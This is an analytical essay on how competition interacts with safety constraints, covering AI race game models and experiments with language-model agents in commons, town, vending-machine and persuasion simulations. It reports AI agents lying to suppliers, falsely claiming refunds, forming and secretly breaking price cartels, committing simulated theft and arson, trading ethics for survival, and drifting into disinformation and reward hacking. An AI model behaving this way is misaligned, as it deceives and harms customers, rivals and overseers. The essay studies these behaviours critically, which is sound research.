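In a very long race, the prize adds almost nothing to income per round, so developers earn mainly from the benefit $b$. Selection can then favour more caution than is good for the developers. For example, with $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$, a regulator that catches half of all unsafe rounds, and a disaster risk of 20%, two safe developers earn 1 point each per round and two unsafe ones earn 1.2 each. But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 0.96, because customers switch to the safe product whenever the regulator catches the unsafe developer. A developer earns more by taking precautions whichever kind of rival it faces, so precautions spread even though they lower everyone's score.

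Han and colleagues infer that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. This advice does not extend to rules that protect the public, because their measure of welfare covers only the developers' payoffs. Even in their version where a disaster hurts the rival, nobody outside the race loses anything.

Conditional safety looks especially strong in long races, partly because the formula for its payoff against an unsafe rival leaves out the risk of disaster, even though a conditionally safe developer facing such a rival skips precautions from the second round on. With no regulator and the same values of $b$ and $c$, conditional safety beats unsafe development under the published formulas at any risk above 25%. If it ran the same risk as its rival, this threshold would be 50%, which is also the level above which precautions are better for the group. Developers that always take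 precautions beat unsafe ones only at a risk above 64%, so responding to the rival is still an advantage, but a smaller one than the formulas imply.

### Models in which developers choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which several teams race to build the first AI, and each chooses the level of precaution that is best for itself given what the others do. It finds that more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More competitors can thus raise the danger in both models, even though teams in the other model copy each other instead of calculating their best choice.

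In the Armstrong model, danger also rises when teams know more about each other. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners if its rivals haven't committed to rewarding restraint. In the earlier example of Ada and Ben, a restriction helped only if the other player could see it, but Ben had made that commitment.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because each would lose more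 if a rival got there first.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait. Tan models the race as a contest to move first.

All of these models assume a large reward for being first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that AI development need not work this way, and lists examples of arrangements that favour cooperation, including shared safety benchmarks, joint testing and proposals to spread exceptional AI profits. In the Han model, anything that reduces $B$ relative to $b$ moves the race from the short kind, where precautions are a disadvantage, toward the long kind, where they can be an advantage.

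### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race in pairs. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine. The player who got furthest won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

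When the maximum is 60%, two players who always choose safe development earn an average of 59 points each, more than double the 27 or so earned by two who never do. An evolutionary model with strong selection nevertheless predicts 98% unsafe play at that maximum. It predicts 99% when the maximum is 10% and 2% when it is 90%.

Real players did not behave like that. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. To match the results, they had to add random experimentation and weaken selection so much that an agent copies someone 50 points ahead with a probability of only 62%. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the model's fit to the data may be only weak evidence about selection.

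A post hoc analysis suggests that players reacted to each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of making an unsafe move next were nearly twice as high if the rival had made one. Players who fell behind also took more risks. This fits the worry that one reckless competitor makes the others reckless, although the analysis does not establish cause and effect.

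Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models and found that the rate of unsafe development varied widely between them. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Humans chose it 56% of the time.

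These rates may not reflect strategy at all. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its comprehension of the game. Its answers were correct 97% of the time on the rules but only 22% of the time on how a move would change the state of the race. Changing the story around the game, but not the payoffs, also increased how often the model chose unsafe development, from never to about a third of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report the comprehension test for the seven models in the main comparison, so we don't know how accurate their answers would be.

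### Why the winner of a tournament depends on the entrants

Tit for tat became famous through Axelrod's tournaments, and conditional safety is the same rule applied to a race. The rule's success depends on who else is playing. With the earlier payoffs, each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses the first round and earns 9 points to the defector's 14.

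In a group of three tit-for-tat players and one constant defector, each tit-for-tat player totals 69 points and the defector 42. If two of the tit-for-tat players are replaced with players who always cooperate, the remaining tit-for-tat player still gets 69, but the defector gets 114 and wins. Tit for tat falls behind only because the other players changed, which may also be why the best performer from Axelrod's second tournament did so much worse in the larger rerun described earlier.

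The result also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 25 points instead of 5, it earns 34 against tit for tat, more than one tit-for-tat player earns against another, and it also wins in the original group. A large prize for finishing first has the same effect in the AI race, where one early defection can be worth more than many rounds of cooperation.

Mistakes can also change the ranking. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and their average drops from 3 points to 2.5 until another mistake breaks the cycle. Two Pavlov players, who switch moves only after a bad result, both defect once and then return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, Pavlov cooperates every other round and averages about half a point, while tit for tat averages nearly 1. Pavlov's dominance in AnankeLabs' tournaments therefore depends partly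 on its 14 opponents and the chosen payoffs.

### Selection that destroys a population and selection that rewards restraint

In the race models, the losing strategy disappears but the population survives. Selection can also favour a trait that wipes out the whole population, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons* (Lansing, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the extreme case in which free-riders overwhelm cooperators and the shared good both depend on disappears.

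AnankeLabs' shared-resource simulation shows how this could happen, although its agents never copy one another. In the mixed groups that survived, maximisers far outscored stabilisers. If agents had imitated high scorers, stabilisers would have become maximisers, each expecting a better score, until too few stabilisers were left to maintain the resource and it collapsed.

Whether real communities follow this path depends on their institutions and surroundings. Lansing and colleagues combined a mathematical model with survey data from 20 subaks, the communities of Balinese farmers that manage shared irrigation. They found several distinct regimes, with correlated responses to environmental threats, and argue that one theory must explain both how the regimes differ and how one shifts to another. The survey covered only subaks that still existed, so it cannot show how often free-riding destroys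 one.

Competitors can also benefit from restraint. Suppose that species A eats B, B eats C, and C eats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A eats less, more of B survives to eat C, which is A's only predator. Ecologists call this effect "survival of the weakest". In the simplest mathematical model, a predator replaces each victim with its own offspring. If all three species hunt at the same rate, each averages a third of the population. If A alone hunts at half that rate, A and B average 40% each and C falls to 20%.

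Yu and Jack (2025), in *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance*, tested whether a learning algorithm would discover survival of the weakest. They simulated three species on a grid, added hunger and natural death so that no species could survive without its prey, and let the algorithm adjust how often one species hunted and in which direction it moved. The algorithm increased that species' population by exploiting survival of the weakest and by steering the species away from predators.

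The algorithm could have given this species a higher hunting rate, but a lower one worked better, so the result is consistent with the rule that an imposed constraint cannot raise the best achievable score. The result also depends on the loop between the species, in which A's restraint helps B, and B attacks A's enemy. A two-developer race has no such loop, because only the rival benefits from a developer's restraint.

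### Whether a restrained agent can copy the winner

An agent facing a more ruthless competitor might adopt the competitor's methods. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, the contest is symmetrical and no group should expect to finish behind the AI. Humans would therefore keep about 99% of the resources. The argument holds whatever the groups eventually want to do with their resources, as long as they can gather them equally well. Christiano credits it to Jessica Taylor.

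The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that this symmetry may fail for some values. His main example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster, the locust will burn it. An agent that wants to build something with the galaxy won't, so it falls behind. It could keep up by copying the locust, but it would then destroy the resources it wanted to use.

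How much the extra speed matters depends on whether the agents want the same galaxies and can defend them. If both set off for the same galaxy from the same distance, the locust arrives first. If they expand in opposite directions and can hold what they reach, a 1% advantage in speed gives the locust only about 3% more volume. One commenter on the talk guesses that defenders have an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, and that letting locusts compete freely would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is sceptical of people who are confident about warfare between galaxies, but neither he nor the commenter offers a model.

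Carlsmith also concedes that his example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for one that beats the agent he cares about. Actual competition may never produce a locust. Competitors also have no single ranking. He notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and the three species on the grid show how much it can matter when each competitor beats one rival and loses to another.

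His other examples bear more directly on safety constraints. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal cannot copy a rival that wins by doing so, and an agent that must protect frail humans has a weakness that its rival lacks. Strategy-stealing therefore works for values about how to use resources, but often not for rules about how to get them. In the AI race, developers can copy any strategy without penalty. Precautions disappear through this copying, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival may stay in business but no longer follows the safety rule.

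An agreement could solve the developers' problem, because between 33% and 78% they would all prefer a race in which everyone takes precautions. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach and enforce. But a locust has no reason to sign one, since it wants the waste that the agreement would prevent. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require stopping such agents from arising or growing powerful, and warns that the control this takes could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

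## Language-model agents that must keep themselves or a group alive

A language model can play a fisher or a townsperson without being trained for the role. The researcher describes the world in a prompt (the text the model responds to), asks for an action, updates the world and asks again. The fixed-rule agents that shared a resource always did what their programmer wrote, but a language-model agent can read a rule, argue about it with other agents and then break it. These simulations mostly measure survival, either of the agents or of the resource that supports them.

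Some of the best-known simulations have no unconstrained baseline. They compare models under the same rules, and the models differ in size, training and skill, so the results can't show what effect the rules had.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a shared lake. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then learns what everyone caught and discusses it with the others in ordinary language. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. A run lasts 12 months.

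If the five agents take 10 tons each in a month, they leave 50 tons, which grow back to 100, so each agent can land 120 tons in a year. If they take 20 tons each in the first month, they get nothing afterwards. But a single greedy agent can land more than 120 tons by taking 30 in the first month while the others take 10 each. The remaining 30 tons grow to 60, and the lake returns to 100 tons if all five then take only 2 tons each for a month. If they take 10 tons each month from then on, the greedy agent lands 132 tons over the year and the others land 112 each.

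Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three versions of the game: the lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full year in 53% of its runs. The figure was 47% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 7% for GPT-4. Most of the others used up the resource in the first month or soon after. These figures are out of date, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier. In a similar game from 2026, GPT-4o kept the resource alive in all five runs.

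Discussion helped the agents cooperate. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived most often, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. Agreements depended almost entirely on persuasion, because only about 1% of the agents' messages fell into the category that includes punishment.

In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable catch before a newcomer joined that had been told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. This difference of three runs out of 15 could be chance, but the average catch also fell by nearly half. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

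### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

The survival rates compare different models, but one GovSim experiment compared the same models with and without an extra sentence in each agent's memory. Piatti and colleagues added a statement that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The statement drew on universalisation, the idea that people should judge an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" On average, the models with this statement sustained the resource for four months longer and gained 29 more units of it.

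The added sentence is not a safety constraint, since the agents could still take as much as they liked. It also stated the largest catch the resource could sustain. In separate tests, the models that were worst at calculating this number also tended to lose the resource soonest. The improvement may therefore have come from the moral question, the number or both. Giving some agents only the number would have separated the two effects. If most of the improvement came from the number, the sentence helped the agents in the same way that the biologist's catch limit helped the skipper, by giving them information they didn't have.

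*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* (Samoylenko) compares agents that maximise their own payoff with agents prompted to consider what would happen if others followed the same rule. The agents share limited computing power. The results suggest that such prompts may be useful, but the results depend on how the prompt specifies the moral agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better.

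### A limit on the most powerful agent

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests a limit more directly. In its simulation, SovSim, four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

In the basic game, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each. In the boss game, three workers choose first, and the boss sees what they took before choosing, still with a limit of $30. The king game removes that limit, so the king can take everything that the three peasants leave.

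An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes another $15, it gets 20 points and the pool refills, so it can earn 240 points over the run. If it takes all $75, it gets 25 points and the game ends.

The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds and the average combined payoff of the four agents.

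| Model | Survival, equal agents | Survival, boss | Survival, king | Group payoff, boss | Group payoff, king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,083 | 953 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 942 | 185 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 195 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 512 | 62 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 704 | 551 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 312 | 54 |

The boss and king games differ only in the limit and the names of the roles. The group earned more with the limit for all six models, and about twice as much on average. Each survival rate comes from only five runs, but the difference for GPT-5 is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

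The limit probably helped the powerful agent too. GPT-5's king earned at most the 185 points its whole group earned. An equal share of the 942 points in the boss game would be about 235, and bosses tended to take more than workers.

The king could have kept to $30 voluntarily, so the limit can't have raised the best score available to it, but it did help the kings that played badly. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one.

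A model can evidently work out long-run consequences when asked and still act as if it had a short horizon. When Borah asked the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that paid more over several rounds, they answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions about a single harvest, yet its pool collapsed in the first round of every king game.

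In Borah's main result, the survival rate across eleven models was lower than in the game of equals by 34.5% with a boss, by 72.7% with a king, and by 87.3% with a king that could lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. The fall with a boss comes from letting one agent move last with more information, not from removing a limit, because the boss has the same limit as everyone else.

### Punishment and elimination

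A group can also try to enforce restraint among its members. Borah describes SanctSim, a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish one another. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning opted out of punishment and free-rode more often than other models, which lowered individual and group payoffs. This finding is about which kinds of model use an enforcement system. Testing the effect of the system itself would require running the same model with and without it.

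*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a society of six agents that gather materials for team projects. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least in total. Sabotaging a rival therefore protects an agent as effectively as working harder. After 40 turns, at most two agents are left, however well the group works together. A rule against sabotage might increase what the group builds and change which agents survive, but it couldn't raise the survival rate above 33%.

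### Five simulated towns

In May 2026, Angelo reported in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that Claude had run the safest of five simulated towns, while Grok's town had died out within four days. Emergence AI, which built the towns, describes them in a blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Emergence World*.

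Ten agents lived in each of the five towns for up to 15 days, with the same ten roles and rules. In four of the towns, each town used a single model for all ten agents. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant. Agents can also pass laws or remove one another by vote.

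The prompts and tool descriptions describe punching, theft and arson as illegal, but nothing prevents an agent from doing them. The prompt lists punching as a way to gain influence, which is one of an agent's needs, and then adds that physical violence is criminal. The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's blog post.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
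| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within 7 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The four single-model towns include every combination of high or low crime with survival or extinction. Claude's town had the least crime and survived. Gemini's agents broke the law constantly, and all of them survived. GPT-5-mini's agents almost never broke the law, and their town had the second least crime. They all died because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to stay alive. Grok's town had high crime and also had no survivors.

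A population can therefore do little harm and still die out. A rule against theft doesn't make an agent recharge, and on a benchmark that counted only violations, dying early would improve a population's score. The GPT-5-mini agents also took few actions of any kind. Akkil and colleagues report that 0.4% of their actions were violations, so two crimes would imply only about 500 actions by the whole town, whereas a single agent in the Claude town took 1,826.

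Even Akkil and colleagues' classification obscures the difference. They label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", a category they define as having an intact population, although all ten agents were dead.

Claude's record also depends on the measure. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against the credit ledger and found 18 cases in the Claude town of agents claiming to be short of credits while holding unspent ones, the most of any town. Grok's town had four verified cases of deception but lasted only about four days, so the two towns' daily rates were similar. A lie told to several agents also counts several times.

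### What the mixed town can and can't show

In the mixed town, an agent running on Claude committed crimes, which none had done in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI infers that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one agent retaliating against one other in a single run. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by an agent called Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

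Grok agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them, but the fall may partly reflect a change in roles. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist, whereas the all-Grok figure covers all ten roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommended physical confrontations.

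Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues say the agents may have developed some restraint. Emergence AI's post suggests a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died by then. The post gives a total of 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, of which two Gemini agents committed 216.

Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but didn't give a number, and it published figures from one representative run of each. It says the overall outcomes were consistent across runs. The prompts are public, so other researchers can check them.

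It is unknown how far differences in capability explain the results. Most of the models were cheaper variants, and the Grok agents used a version without step-by-step reasoning. An agent that plans poorly could easily forget to recharge or fail to earn credits, whether or not it obeys the law. Akkil and colleagues say that they are not ranking the models or making causal claims about them.

The experiment's main limitation is that every town had the same prohibitions, so there is no unconstrained baseline. A test of the prohibitions would compare ten copies of one model with them to ten copies of the same model without them. Emergence AI recommends formally verified limits, which would make forbidden actions impossible. The experiment did not test such limits either, because agents in every town could punch, steal and burn buildings.

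### When survival conflicts with ethics or with the task

Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, gave three agents the goal of surviving an increasingly dangerous text adventure. One agent ran on GPT-4o, and the other two used Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty as probabilities. In the first version, from February 2025, Waldner and Miikkulainen concluded that the agents ignored ethical considerations when danger increased, and warned that designing agents to prioritise survival might make unethical decisions more likely. They revised the paper in May and again in July 2025, so this conclusion may not be their final one.

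The experiment varied the danger but did not compare agents under an ethical rule with agents without one. It suggests that self-preservation can conflict with a constraint to protect others, but it doesn't measure how much such a constraint would reduce survival. The danger also rose as the game progressed, so other changes during the game could have contributed to the results.

Self-preservation can also interfere with an agent's task. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents told to fetch treasure from the north. In one condition, the route led through a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge or turned back, while Gemini and Claude agents kept heading for the treasure.

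The agents had no rule against entering the poison, so the difference reflects the models' own behaviour. Such a rule would have kept more of the Gemini and Claude agents alive but reduced the treasure they could reach. Whether that is better performance depends on whether the designer values treasure or survival more.

### Keeping a quantity within bounds

AnankeLabs' stabiliser was forced by its program to keep its resource above a fixed level. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) asks whether a language model can follow a similar rule over a long run when it is only instructed to.

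In one test, the model manages two or more quantities, each with a target, and both too much and too little are harmful, as with body temperature. Random shocks sometimes push a quantity out of range, and the best response may be to wait. In another test, more of each quantity is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the model scores best by keeping the quantities in balance.

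Pihlakas reports that in earlier versions of these tests, models occasionally switched to maximising one quantity and neglected the others, and continued even when their rewards became negative. These models did too much of one thing, whereas the GPT-5-mini agents did too little. This is a robustness problem in the sense used for the gridworlds, because staying within the bounds would have raised the models' scores. Pihlakas gives no failure rates in this account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

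One suspected cause is that the model may copy patterns from the record of its own past actions, which it receives each time it chooses. Pihlakas proposes to test this by shortening the record, and also to try repeating the instructions at intervals and resetting the model to an earlier point when it starts to drift. The experiments would run many combinations of these and other changes, and compare the model's choices with those of a simple handwritten rule.

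In the current tests, the latest quantities are enough to work out the best action, so a model that saw only those might do better than one that saw the whole record.

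## Language-model agents competing for money, customers or points

In the lake and town simulations, an agent that took too much or forgot to recharge lost something it needed, whereas a shopkeeper who lies to a supplier harms the supplier. Rules against lying, price-fixing or withholding refunds protect others, so an agent that follows them may never recover what it gives up, however long the run. Competitions for money, votes or attention could show how large that loss is, but only if some of the agents have a rule that otherwise identical agents lack.

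### Running a vending machine for a year

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one simulated year. The score is the bank balance at the end. The model's jobs include ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees, according to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. Some suppliers try to exploit the model, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business.

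In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another and trade goods. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, which leads to price wars. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the single-player ranking with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three newer models. Over six runs each, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

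All three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Earlier high earners also mistreated customers and rivals. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 in February 2026, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* says that in the Arena it organised a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 and invented rival bids to show suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

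### Whether the misconduct earned the money

It's tempting to conclude that dishonesty pays. The Arena results, which set models directly against one another, don't show a consistent pattern.

| Contest (2026) | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds; GPT-5.5 used clean tactics |
| May | Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
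| June | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing; Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol 2 and Kimi K3 1 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | No price-fixing; all three deceived suppliers |

The April account comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. The July figures come from a Japanese summary on the news aggregator TechFeed. The model with the worst reported conduct did not win in April, June or July, but in May Opus 4.8 lost to an older Claude model that had behaved worse.

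Most of the failures that Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) describes have nothing to do with honesty, although its subtitle, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", suggests that honesty lowered performance. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped.

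Negotiation is the only failure that honesty might explain. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lies may have helped. Even a small discount could affect the ranking. If a machine sells 30 drinks a day, a lie that takes ten cents off the wholesale price of each saves about $1,100 a year, more than four times the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 on the single-player leaderboard. But nobody has measured how much of Opus 4.7's discount came from lying and how much from ordinary haggling.

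Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 at different reasoning settings, and it earned much more at "High" than at "Max". Andon Labs suspects that longer reasoning filled the model's memory faster, so that it had to summarise and discard its records more often. A setting unrelated to ethics made a large difference to earnings, which is a good reason not to attribute the gap between two different models to how ethically they behaved.

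Andon Labs does not appear to have published a comparison of the same model playing with and without a rule such as "do not lie to suppliers, and pay every refund you owe", so its rankings can't show how much money such a rule costs an agent. The comparison would also need many more runs. If final balances typically vary by $2,000 from run to run, an experimenter would need about 60 runs with the rule and 60 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a cost of $1,000. In the Arena, the experimenter would also have to test the rule on one agent and then on all of them, because the prices an honest agent faces depend on whether its rivals are honest.

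### When refusing to fix prices pays

Rivals can make it profitable to obey a ban on price-fixing. In one Arena run, Opus 4.8 agreed with two competitors to raise prices and charged about 34% more for its main drinks. Suppose three machines share 90 customers a day, a drink costs $1 wholesale, and competition keeps the retail price at $2. Each machine then earns $30 a day. If all three raise the price by 34%, to $2.68, and no customers leave, each earns about $50.

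A machine that stays at $2 while the other two charge $2.68 gets all 90 customers and earns $90 a day. So an agent that refuses to join a cartel earns more than its members, but only until they cut their prices. If they take a week to react, it earns about $277 more than it would have by joining. After that it earns about $20 a day less than it would have in a stable cartel, which wipes out the gain within another two weeks. Over a whole year, the ban would cost all three sellers money and save their customers the same amount.

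GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in the June contest and finished ahead of Fable 5, which made all the proposals. That fits the example, although GPT-5.5 may have been better at running a shop. The way the contest ranks agents also matters, because a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally does little for an agent that only needs to outrank its rivals.

Breaking a cartel agreement in secret is more profitable than refusing one openly, because the others keep their prices high for longer. In the July contest, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week. It also offered a competitor bulk discounts if the competitor followed Opus 5's retail prices.

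It is also uncertain how often models collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, though Andon Labs says this doesn't fully explain the difference.

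### Training a model to win an audience

The vending-machine models were already trained when they entered the competition. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the effect of training models on the results of competition. Language models wrote competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated audience members, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writers on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained the writers to predict what the audience would think.

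The trained models won more often, and their messages became less honest. The table gives the main figures, all relative to the model before training.

| Setting | Gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

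A large relative increase can be small in absolute terms. For example, an increase of 188.6% would take disinformation from 1 post in 100 to about 3 in 100. But the dishonesty increased even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. An instruction is a weak safety constraint if a model can ignore it, particularly when training rewards the model for doing so.

Dishonesty and success rose together in the experiment, but this doesn't show that dishonesty caused the success. Training may have made the pitches livelier, with some false claims as a by-product. El and Zou could have tested this by removing every deceptive message from the training data and training a second model on the rest. If that model also gained 6% in sales, removing the deception would not have reduced the benefit. If it gained only 2%, about two thirds of the benefit would have depended on deception.

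Even a real gain from deception may not last once rivals copy the tactic. When an audience chooses between two pitches, each sale one seller gains is a sale the other loses. If both sellers train their models in the same way, neither should expect to gain, and buyers read more deceptive advertising. The AI race in which every developer skips precautions has the same structure. In this setting, sellers would lose little under a rule that bound them both, but a seller bound alone might lose customers.

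### Four copies competing for attention

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety constraint on agents that rewrite tweets to make them more engaging. It addresses in-context reward hacking, in which a model pursues a proxy score in increasingly harmful ways over repeated attempts, without further training.

In their method, the model first lists safety rules for the task, then writes five candidate tweets. It makes four more by combining some of these and rewriting others, and a separate model picks one of the nine. The paper describes this choice as a balance between safety and effectiveness, but the only criterion in the prompt printed in its appendix is safety.

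In the competition, four copies of the same model each wrote a tweet. GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging one, and all four agents received it as the starting point for the next round. Wan and colleagues scored toxicity with an automatic tool and checked whether it tended to rise over each ten-round sequence. It rose in 69% of sequences with unconstrained GPT-4 agents and 26% with constrained ones. With GPT-3.5 agents, it rose in 50% of sequences without the constraint and 47% with it.

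Random fluctuation alone would make toxicity appear to rise in about half of the sequences. So the unconstrained GPT-3.5 agents showed no clear tendency to become more toxic, and the constraint had little to correct. The constraint had a large effect for GPT-4, but the constrained agents selected tweets using ratings from the same toxicity tool that Wan and colleagues used to evaluate them.

When a GPT-4 agent worked alone, toxicity rose in 76% of the sequences, slightly more often than in the contest. There's therefore no sign that competition made the problem worse, although Wan and colleagues attribute the rise among the unconstrained GPT-4 agents to it. The constraint reduced toxicity in both settings.

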